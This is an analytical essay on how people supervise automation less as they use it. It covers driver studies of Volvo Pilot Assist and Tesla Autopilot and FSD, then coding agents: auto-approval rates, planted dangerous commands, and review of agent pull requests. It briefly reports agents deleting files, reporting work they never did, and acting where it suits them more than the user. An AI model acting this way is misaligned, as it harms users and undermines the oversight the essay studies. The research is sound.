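Volvo's Pilot Assist combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and a set distance from the car in front, with steering that holds the car in its lane. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Drivers counted as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had taken their hands off the wheel. After a month of using Pilot Assist, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

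Those figures come from a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS first announced a study of 20 drivers and said that Pilot Assist users became more than twice as likely to disengage. It then found errors in the coding of the Volvo video and had all of that footage recoded. The researchers also dropped the ten drivers who had used a Range Rover Evoque, because their footage had not been validated in the same way. The corrected effect, based on the remaining ten drivers, was larger than the one first announced.

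The corrected ratios are still easy to misread. Reagan and colleagues analysed odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so "17 times as likely" probably means 17 times the odds. If drivers had both hands off the wheel 1% of the time at first, 17 times the odds would be about 15% of the time. Taking both hands off the wheel broke Pilot Assist's rules, but a driver can do so and still watch the road closely.

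With adaptive cruise control alone, the same drivers were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often, throughout the study. This counts against the idea that they relaxed only because they had got used to the car and the cameras, which should have affected every kind of driving. More likely, they relaxed because Pilot Assist took over the steering, which had kept their eyes on the road. But the comparison is based on little driving. IIHS reported that only 4 of the 10 drivers used cruise control alone once they knew both features, and those 4 seldom did. The Range Rover drivers, who had only cruise control and used it often, looked at or picked up their phones more as they got used to it, although they didn't text more.

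Drivers also choose when to switch the feature on. Some may have learned to save Pilot Assist for quiet stretches of road, where they would have been more likely to use a phone anyway. In that case, part of the rise would come from drivers learning when the system works well.

### Drivers who were distracted from the start

A larger follow-up found the same rise in some drivers but not others. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 people, again in Volvo S90s, and compared their first two weeks with their last two. The cars received two software updates during the three years of data collection, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups.

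| Group | Drivers | Pilot Assist software | Distraction with Pilot Assist over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Original | Rose |
| B | 10 | Improved lane centring | Rose |
| C | 9 | Improved lane centring and updated attention reminders | High throughout |

Group A may be the same drivers as the 2021 sample, because the car and the number of drivers match, so group B is the more reliable confirmation of the earlier result. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), this was true both of people who used the feature a lot and people who hardly used it.

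Group C was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used Pilot Assist, even though its cars had the updated reminders. This doesn't show that the reminders failed, because the researchers had also changed their recruitment and enrolled only frequent highway drivers in this group. Partial automation works best on highways, so these drivers may have seen it perform well within days. A comparison of two-week periods would miss any change in their behavior that happened that quickly.

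Group C's behavior is hard to explain with a feedback loop that builds up slowly. The loop may have run quickly for these drivers, or they may have arrived with habits or beliefs that led them to check little from the first day. For Groups A and B, two periods are too few to tell whether attention had levelled off by the end of the month or was still falling.

### Learning to answer the reminder

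Another team from IIHS and the AgeLab studied how drivers respond to a car's attention warnings. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot or any other partial automation. The drivers drove a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles.

At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, the car showed a written message, a hands-on-wheel icon and a flashing blue light. The driver could clear this reminder by turning the wheel slightly, tapping the turn-signal stalk or toggling a dial on the wheel. If the driver did none of these soon enough, the car gave louder and more insistent warnings, and eventually slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the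 rest of the trip.

Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, which disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Three drivers had 4 of the lockouts between them. A fourth driver had the other 12, so the lockouts evidently didn't deter that driver.

IIHS reports how the warnings changed between the first week and the fourth. The table also shows the change in the share of reminders that escalated, calculated from the other figures.

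| Measure | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Up 26% |
| Rate of escalated warnings | Down 64% |
| Share of reminders that escalated (calculated) | Down about 71% |

The average reminder also became about half a second shorter after the first week. But during the reminders, and in the 10 seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly did other things, looked away from the road and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once a reminder ended. The reminder figures alone could therefore give the false impression that drivers had become better supervisors.

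The design of the reminder helps explain this. Drivers could clear it in three ways, none of which required looking at the road. Nudging the wheel while reading a message worked as well as checking the traffic first, and took less effort. About half of the warnings also came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough for the sensor. The reminders were therefore a poor sign of inattention, but drivers reliably learned from them how soon they had to nudge the wheel.

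The number of reminders rose by a quarter, and drivers were disengaged for a larger share of the time around them, so they must have spent more time disengaged near reminders for each mile they drove. The larger share alone could have arisen even if drivers were no less attentive overall. Attentive drivers might have learned to rest a hand on the wheel in a way that the sensor detected, so that more of the remaining reminders came from moments of real inattention. But the number of reminders should then have fallen. These figures don't show what drivers did during the rest of each trip.

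It is less clear whether this made the roads more dangerous. IIHS notes that the risk of a crash grows with the length of a lapse in attention, so a reminder that breaks one long lapse into several short ones may help. But if the lapses become too frequent, the moments of attention between them are of little use. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", and that cars need better safeguards to turn that change into attentive driving.

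The study bears on the feedback loop because it shows how a product can record full supervision while people actually check less. In Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, some participants opened every relevant reading but failed to take the information in. Tesla's drivers could appear to supervise with less effort, because they only had to prove that a hand was on the wheel.

### Attention without a measure of trust

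When IIHS announced its 2020 results, it said that drivers disengage more "as they develop trust in automated systems". Trust is a reasonable guess, but the instruments in the Volvos recorded only which features were on, what drivers did with their hands, their speed and their location. Drivers could also have disengaged more because they were bored or had learned that the road ahead was easy.

The trials also don't cover the car's errors. To follow the loop further, researchers would need to record how often the car made an error, how often the driver noticed, and whether drivers who noticed fewer errors came to trust the car more. The trials do show that drivers checked less as they gained experience with automation, but even that didn't happen in group C.

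The studies were also small. One unusual driver can shift the average a lot in a group of 9 or 10, and in the Autopilot trial a single driver produced three-quarters of the lockouts. The cars are also old. The Volvos were 2017 models, and when the 14 volunteers used Autopilot, it monitored their attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. Newer systems work on more kinds of road, which gives drivers more opportunities to look away, and they may monitor drivers differently.

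### More miles and more subscribers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the system that most needs a new trial. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route on city streets and highways. Despite the name, the driver has to supervise it throughout, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Its use has grown greatly. The yearly figures below come from Sawyer Merritt, who follows the company closely, and were reported by Teslarati.

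| Year | Miles driven with FSD | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million | – |
| 2022 | 80 million | 13 |
| 2023 | 670 million | 8.4 |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion | 1.9 |

Tesla announced more than 8 billion miles in February 2026. By 3 August the total had passed 13 billion, including 5 billion in cities, according to Tesla figures quoted in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026). Owners therefore drove about 5.7 billion miles in the first seven months of the year, more than in the whole of 2025. *FSD累计行驶超150亿英里，技术壁垒到底有多高？* (底盘研究组, 2026), an AI-generated article that credits Tesla's own tracker, gives more than 15 billion by the end of September. The source is weak, but the figure roughly fits the pace of the preceding months.

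Subscriptions have grown more slowly than miles. Tesla counted 0.95 million subscriptions at the end of June 2025 and 1.48 million a year later. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that there were 1.74 million by the end of September 2026, and that 75% of Tesla's new cars in North America came with FSD, up from 55% one quarter earlier.

Some of this growth looks like people handing over more of their driving, though it may not all reflect rising trust. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD Supervised Hits 10 Billion Miles; Full Self-Driving Still Delayed* (2026) reports that daily use rose from about 14 million miles at the start of the year to 29 million by late April. Subscriptions rose from 1.10 million at the end of December to 1.28 million at the end of March and 1.48 million at the end of June. Daily miles per subscription therefore rose from about 13 to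 between 20 and 23, so new subscribers can't account for the whole increase.

Free trials might account for a good part of the rest. A Tesla executive quoted by Stumpf said in October that every new Tesla comes with a free month of FSD. Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised* lists free trials among the causes of growth, which implies that the mileage total includes trial drivers. If it does, it includes miles from people who aren't counted as subscribers. Briefly also lists the growing number of Teslas on the road and the company's robotaxis. People also drive different distances in January and April. And Tesla kept changing the software and winning approval in new countries, so owners could use FSD on trips where they previously had to drive themselves.

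Subscription counts are no better as a measure of drivers' trust. Tesla's figure includes people who bought FSD outright, who are still counted if they stop trusting it. Electrek's *Tesla discloses 'FSD subscriber' count for the first time* put their share at 70% at the end of 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 it was about half. Cancellations among monthly subscribers would be more informative, but Tesla had not published them by October. Even then, a driver might cancel just to save the $99 a month.

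Even if trust did rise, it may only have kept pace with improvements in FSD. It would be evidence of the feedback loop if trust rose faster than reliability and drivers checked less, but we can't tell that from mileage or subscriptions. The mileage does show how much is at stake. By late April, Tesla drivers were covering as many miles with FSD every 36 seconds as the 14 Autopilot volunteers covered in their whole trial.

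### What crashes can and can't say about attention

Ian Reagan, who led the Volvo studies, said in IIHS's 2020 announcement that crash investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every probe IIHS had seen of a fatal crash with partial automation.

That pattern partly reflects which cases reach an investigator. If the car makes a mistake and the driver corrects it, there is usually no crash to investigate. Investigators would therefore see a long series of drivers who failed to step in even if nearly all drivers did step in. Neville Moray's objection to the word "complacency" also applies. To say that a driver was watching too little, an investigator has to know what a properly attentive driver could have done in the time available.

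In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). The inquiry covered nearly 3 million cars, according to George's *Tesla Says It Has 1.1 Million Full Self-Driving Subscribers, Amid Controveries*. By 3 December, the agency had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 mandatory crash reports from companies. These alleged that cars had run red lights, entered opposing lanes or driven straight on from lanes marked for turning. When it opened the inquiry, NHTSA noted that some cars appeared to have moved into an opposing lane with little notice to the driver or opportunity to intervene.

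In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla also had to supply a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing how the car classified the driver's attention, whether it detected hands on the wheel, what warnings it gave, and what the driver did with the steering, brakes and accelerator. An investigator can use this record to distinguish a driver who was looking at a phone and had ten seconds to react from one who was watching the road and had half a second.

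A distracted driver may also never discover that the car broke a traffic law. If the car runs a red light at an empty junction while the driver reads a message, the trip ends safely and seems like another success. A driver who was watching would probably have braked, and might have trusted the car less afterwards. In the seen error rate, r is close to zero for that mistake, though it would be close to 1 if the car had crashed.

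NHTSA's other large FSD inquiry concerns poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), by which time it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA*. NHTSA often needs this step before it asks for a recall, but it doesn't always lead to one.

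In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The Autopilot volunteers spent a month answering the car's reminders, usually with a nudge of the wheel. A driver who gets used to waiting for a prompt is in particular danger when an alert comes late, and has no protection when the car doesn't detect the problem. The nine crashes don't show whether the drivers had formed this habit, and some might have crashed even while watching the road.

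This record of cases is probably incomplete. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* adds that NHTSA thought Tesla might be under-reporting related crashes. Reports of deaths have continued since the upgrade. In June 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver had told sheriff's deputies that a driving assistance system was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

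After a crash, the public often learns little more than that the system was on. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data confirmed the system was on, but the published record was redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in federal filings in November, with the same problem. A reader of these records can't tell whether the driver was watching.

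Teslarati reports that between 10 April and 5 June 2026, cars using FSD in the Netherlands had 3.5 times fewer collisions than cars driven manually, and none on highways in more than 16.6 million kilometres. This is evidence in FSD's favour, although the comparison may mix different roads and drivers. But a collision rate measures the car and its driver together, so on its own it doesn't show how well drivers supervise. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its drivers catch all but one in 1,000 of those errors. Another makes an error every 10,000 miles, and its drivers catch all but one in 100. Both crash once per million miles, even though the second system's drivers miss ten times as large a share of its errors. Dutch owners had also had FSD for eight weeks at most, so it is too early to tell from these figures how they will supervise it after a year.

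NHTSA's request to Tesla could help with that. The agency asked for the date each car in the fleet first got FSD and, for each reported incident, how many days the car had had FSD and how many miles it had driven with FSD engaged. If attention keeps falling with use, as it did in Volvo groups A and B, violations that an attentive driver could have prevented should become more common per mile the longer a car has had FSD. Analysts would have to allow for software updates and for families who share a car. They would also have to ask drivers what they had expected the car to do, because vehicle logs don't record that.

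## What users do as they get used to coding agents

The car trials filmed a few dozen volunteers for about a month each. Companies that sell coding agents can log what hundreds of thousands of people do over many months, although the logs don't show whether anyone was looking at the screen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used such logs to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval far more often, but they also interrupted it more often, which suggests they had not simply stopped supervising it.

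### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting (32% of cases) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users have to follow the work to some extent to notice either kind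 of problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

The interruptions may instead repair problems that earlier checks would have caught. Someone who sees a bad command at an approval prompt can refuse it. With prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting, perhaps after the agent has taken several more steps that depend on the mistake. Automatic approval should therefore increase interruptions somewhat, even if nobody watches more closely. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because if experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, they would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with it on and only 1% with it off to produce the two averages. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks, which need more human input,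 may account for some of the rest.

Anthropic could distinguish active supervision from repair by reporting how far the agent had got when users interrupted it and how much of its work they then undid. Early interruptions would suggest supervision, while late ones after which users undid much of the work would suggest repair. Neither measure would reveal errors that nobody noticed in the roughly 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt.

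The longest turns also grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile of turn length (only one turn in a thousand lasts longer) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the change was among the most ambitious uses. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. This is weak evidence for growing trust, because users may adopt a new model gradually and the published curve is a seven-day average, and both could hide a sudden jump. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.

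Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent improved. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The reduction in supervision looks justified. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, so an error that both Claude and the user missed would count as a success.

### What people approve and stop being asked about

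Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of approval prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate for commands doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will still approve 99%. Users approve plans less often, which shows that they don't accept everything the agent proposes. But people often reject a plan because they want a different approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

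Standing permissions are better evidence of how much people delegate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed all prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

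A permission like this can outlast the reason for granting it. A user who allows Python in March so that the agent can run one script has also allowed whatever the agent writes in Python in June. The agent's autonomy can therefore grow without the user deciding anything further or trusting it more. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that permission systems shouldn't treat them as evidence of a stable preference.

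*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody files a report when a session goes well.

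### The planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how often people approve something they should refuse. The testers used a coding agent in a study environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

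The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
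| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Willison accepted that people get tired of confirming actions, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. These testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so combining their refusals with the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A long run of harmless prompts may have made them careless, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic didn't report what the testers believed about the agent, so the decline could be due to either boredom or trust.

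The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. A tester has little to lose if a command wipes a practice environment, so by the earlier rule for when a check is worth the effort, reading such prompts closely may not have been worthwhile. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The choice of commands favoured the automated check, because Anthropic built it to block destructive actions. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly, since it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default.

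People did much better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these. Most refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, but only 4 of the 34 stopped it from phoning the airport.

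These participants were also paid and had nothing at stake, so low stakes alone can't explain the testers' 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was short. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants often had reason to refuse, whereas a coding agent's user might see one bad command in hundreds. The two results suggest that people can review actions reasonably well when the actions are few, clear and often wrong, which is unlike ordinary use of a good coding agent.

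### Whether people check elsewhere instead

Developers who carefully review their agent's code may be no more careful about approving its actions. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review can only partly make up for such approvals, because an agent can read a password file or delete data while writing a function that looks perfect.

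Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer approval or more safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven types of action. More autonomy went with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations, and with more use of safeguards in none. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more, and the gap remained.

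*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, so it can show changes that self-reports from a single survey can't. It found movement in both directions. One participant said they had been "a lot more cautious" six months earlier, while another said they now spent more time asking whether code was correct and secure. Among people who answered both surveys, work shifted towards verification on average, possibly because writing code now takes less time and checking is therefore a larger part of the job.

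In the survey reported in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), heavier users trusted agents modestly more and were more likely to trust the agent over themselves. They were no less worried about relying on it too much. The survey compared different people at one time, so heavier users may have trusted agents more because people who already trusted them used them more.

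### Who reviews the code that agents write

Public software projects offer evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' makers. An agent or a person proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues can review it, and someone with authority merges it into the project or turns it down. The hosting site, GitHub, records what they do.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

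Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments points to habit under a growing workload, because people whose trust was justified would approve more without inspecting less. That doesn't follow, because someone with good reason to expect fewer errors should also spend less time looking for them, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The researchers didn't measure whether the code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found no decline in how varied, technical or constructive their comments were. If the reviewers had barely been reading the code, their comments might have become less substantial.

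By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025, but about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. This is compatible with the rise in approvals, because people may review more of an agent's work while each reviewer checks it less carefully. In the model's terms, the share checked, *v*, would rise while the chance of catching an error, *d*, fell. Reviewers may also remain stricter with agents. In five projects examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests, compared with 53% of people's.

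The share without human review is much higher in more recent counts. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. A later Amplifying release (2026) covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Source | Merged pull requests counted | Share without review |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents', mid-2025 | Over 50% |
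| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents', early 2026 | About 14% |
| Amplifying | 230 from agents, May–June 2026 | 44.3% |
| Amplifying | Codex only, autumn 2026 | 96.5% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the sources cover different projects and define "review" differently. Amplifying's 44.3% counts only reviews by someone other than the author, and its Codex figure counts any review record on GitHub. A programmer who works alone, reads every line and merges the code leaves no such record. Agarwal and colleagues found that one of their comparisons reversed when they changed whether the person who started the agent counted as an independent reviewer.

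A recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 57.63% of reviewed agent pull requests had comments only from other agents. The figure for human-written code was nearly as high, at 52.93%, so much of this may reflect the general spread of automated review rather than special trust in agents' code.

### Failures that people forget or forgive

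Failures can bring trust back down only if users notice and remember them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to classify ways agents depart from what users expect, such as ignoring an instruction or reporting work they never did. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to recall an agent failure they had experienced, and only 36 described a specific one. Each participant later read concrete examples of five types of failure. In 187 of the 365 cases, participants said they had experienced that type. People's impression of an agent may therefore rest on even fewer errors than they noticed at the time.

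Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They also rated a type of failure as less serious, and were more willing to delegate again, if they had experienced it. This may mean that experiencing a failure weakens its effect on trust, or that people learned how to deal with it. But Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, so people who gave up on agents after a serious failure were probably missing from the sample.

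### Other reasons for the same numbers

People who drop out can also distort Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users. The comparison covered only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the other 80 do, the auto-approval rate doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

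Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%. A typical instruction from a user who was expert in their task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Longer runs may therefore come partly from better instructions, although Claude rated both the expertise and the success.

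OpenAI's figures show similar growth and are similarly hard to interpret. According to The Next Web, active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, while requests for tasks of an estimated eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold, or about twofold per user. But the mix of users was also changing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users who weren't developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. Better models could also have made longer tasks worth attempting, even for users whose trust had risen only as much as the models' reliability.

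Some of the early rise in automatic approval may also have come from people adjusting Claude Code to their taste, since it still started in Manual mode. The later switch to auto mode as the default doesn't affect Anthropic's figures, because it began only on 14 August 2026.

### What a test of the loop would need

None of these studies measured users' trust, their checking and the agent's actual errors together for the same users. A good test would follow everyone who starts using an agent, including those who later quit. Researchers would regularly ask them the trust questions proposed earlier and record which results they open or test. Experts would also examine a random sample of the agent's work, including work the user never looked at. If the true error rate is around 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 examined tasks. Some users would need to stay on one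 version of the agent, so that a rise in their trust couldn't come from a better model.

The step from less checking to more trust has the least evidence. Anthropic's change of default in August made it possible to study this step, because Enterprise customers and API users kept the old default for a time. If Anthropic had asked both groups about their expectations of the agent before and after the change, a larger rise in trust among users moved to auto mode would have supported the idea of a feedback loop, provided the agent hadn't become more reliable for them. Auto mode blocks some errors itself, so a study would have to count those. Enterprise customers also differ from individual subscribers, but Anthropic could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new users to one default or the other.

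## What sellers gain and lose when users trust more

The company that chooses an agent's default settings often earns more when people delegate more. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it would worry him if the yearly AI token bill of an engineer on a $500,000 salary came to less than half that salary (Caro-Burnett, *Delegation and Oversight*, 2026). Tokens are the units of text that AI companies bill for, and Nvidia sells the chips that process them.

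When an agent makes a mistake, the loss may fall on the user who has to repair the work, or on a third party, such as a team whose file the agent deleted. The seller may also bear some of the loss later, through compensation, fines and lost customers. The seller's share of the loss largely determines whether the seller gains when users trust the agent more than they should.

### When trust overshoot pays

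Take the agent from the running example, which gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a user whose checks catch 80% of errors. With calibrated trust, this user delegates 100 tasks a month and checks them all, so 2 errors get through. With trust overshoot, the user delegates 200 tasks and checks one in five, so 16.8 errors get through on average. Suppose the seller makes $1 on each task, each missed error does $50 of damage, and a share s of that damage eventually comes back to the seller. The seller's monthly profit is then

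calibrated trust: 100 − 100s

trust overshoot: 200 − 840s

| Share of the damage that reaches the seller | Profit with calibrated trust | Profit with trust overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $200 |
| 5% | $95 | $158 |
| 10% | $90 | $116 |
| 20% | $80 | $32 |

The seller prefers overshoot when s, the share of the damage it pays for, is below about 13.5%. At 5%, overshoot earns the seller an extra $63 a month and does $740 more damage, $703 of which other people bear. The total gains still exceed the losses if the extra delegation and the time saved on checking are worth more than $640 a month to the user, after paying for the tasks.

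The share s depends on whether anyone notices an error and traces it to the product. Unnoticed errors inflate trust the most, and a seller is least likely to pay for them.

Sellers also have good reasons to raise trust. If a user expects an agent to be right 80% of the time and it is actually right 90% of the time, correcting that belief can help both the user and the seller. But a seller with a low s keeps gaining as trust rises past 90%.

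### How a seller chooses an autonomy ceiling

Caro-Burnett's model, dated 30 November 2026, explains why a seller might limit autonomy even when errors cost it little. The seller offers a menu of products, each with a price, an interface and an autonomy ceiling, which is the largest share of a task the user may delegate. A richer interface gives the user more ways to guide and oversee the work, such as permission settings and activity logs.

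Users differ in their readiness to delegate, x, which is the value they would get from delegating a task if the AI made no errors. Doing the task themselves is worth 1, and x is always above 1. If a user delegates a share q of the task and expects to lose ℓ per unit of delegated work through errors, their payoff before the price is

1 − q + q(x − ℓ)

Delegation therefore benefits the user only if the expected loss ℓ is below x − 1, where x is the user's readiness. The AI has more information than the user about how reliable it will be on the task, and it offers to continue whenever ℓ is below x, because its payoff doesn't include what the user could have achieved alone. If x is 1.5, the AI offers to act at any expected loss up to 1.5, although the user would want it to stop at 0.5. The user can't see ℓ, so they have to decide based on its average over all the cases in which the AI would offer.

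Caro-Burnett's main result is that the most profitable menu never gives a readier user less autonomy or a worse interface, under certain conditions on how readiness and reliability vary. The least ready users may get no delegation, and the most ready may all get the same top product with full autonomy. Users who delegate more gain more from accurate work, so they will pay more for tools that improve accuracy.

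The seller limits the cheaper products partly to protect sales of the expensive one. As a simplified example, the table gives the most that each of two users would pay per month.

| | Limited autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Less ready user | $15 | $20 |
| Readier user | $20 | $60 |

If the seller offers only full autonomy, it can earn $40 by charging each user $20, or $60 by selling only to the more willing user. It earns $70 by selling limited autonomy to the less willing user for $15 and full autonomy to the more willing one for $55. The more willing user would get $5 more in value than they pay under either plan, so they have no reason to switch to the cheaper one. Limiting autonomy in the cheaper plan raises profit even if the agent never makes a mistake, so a limit on its own is poor evidence that a seller is being careful.

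In this model, readiness is fixed and users know how reliable AI agents are on average, so experience can't change their trust and there is no feedback loop. The model can't show whether a seller would want trust overshoot, but a possible risk is that if overshoot made people overvalue delegation, a similar menu would sell them more autonomy, whether or not they were good at checking.

Caro-Burnett also scored 35 AI products and deployments and found a correlation of 0.55 between autonomy and interface richness, and 0.90 among 14 general-purpose commercial ones. This is weak evidence because Caro-Burnett chose the examples and scored them with ChatGPT's help.

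### An agent that profits from sounding confident

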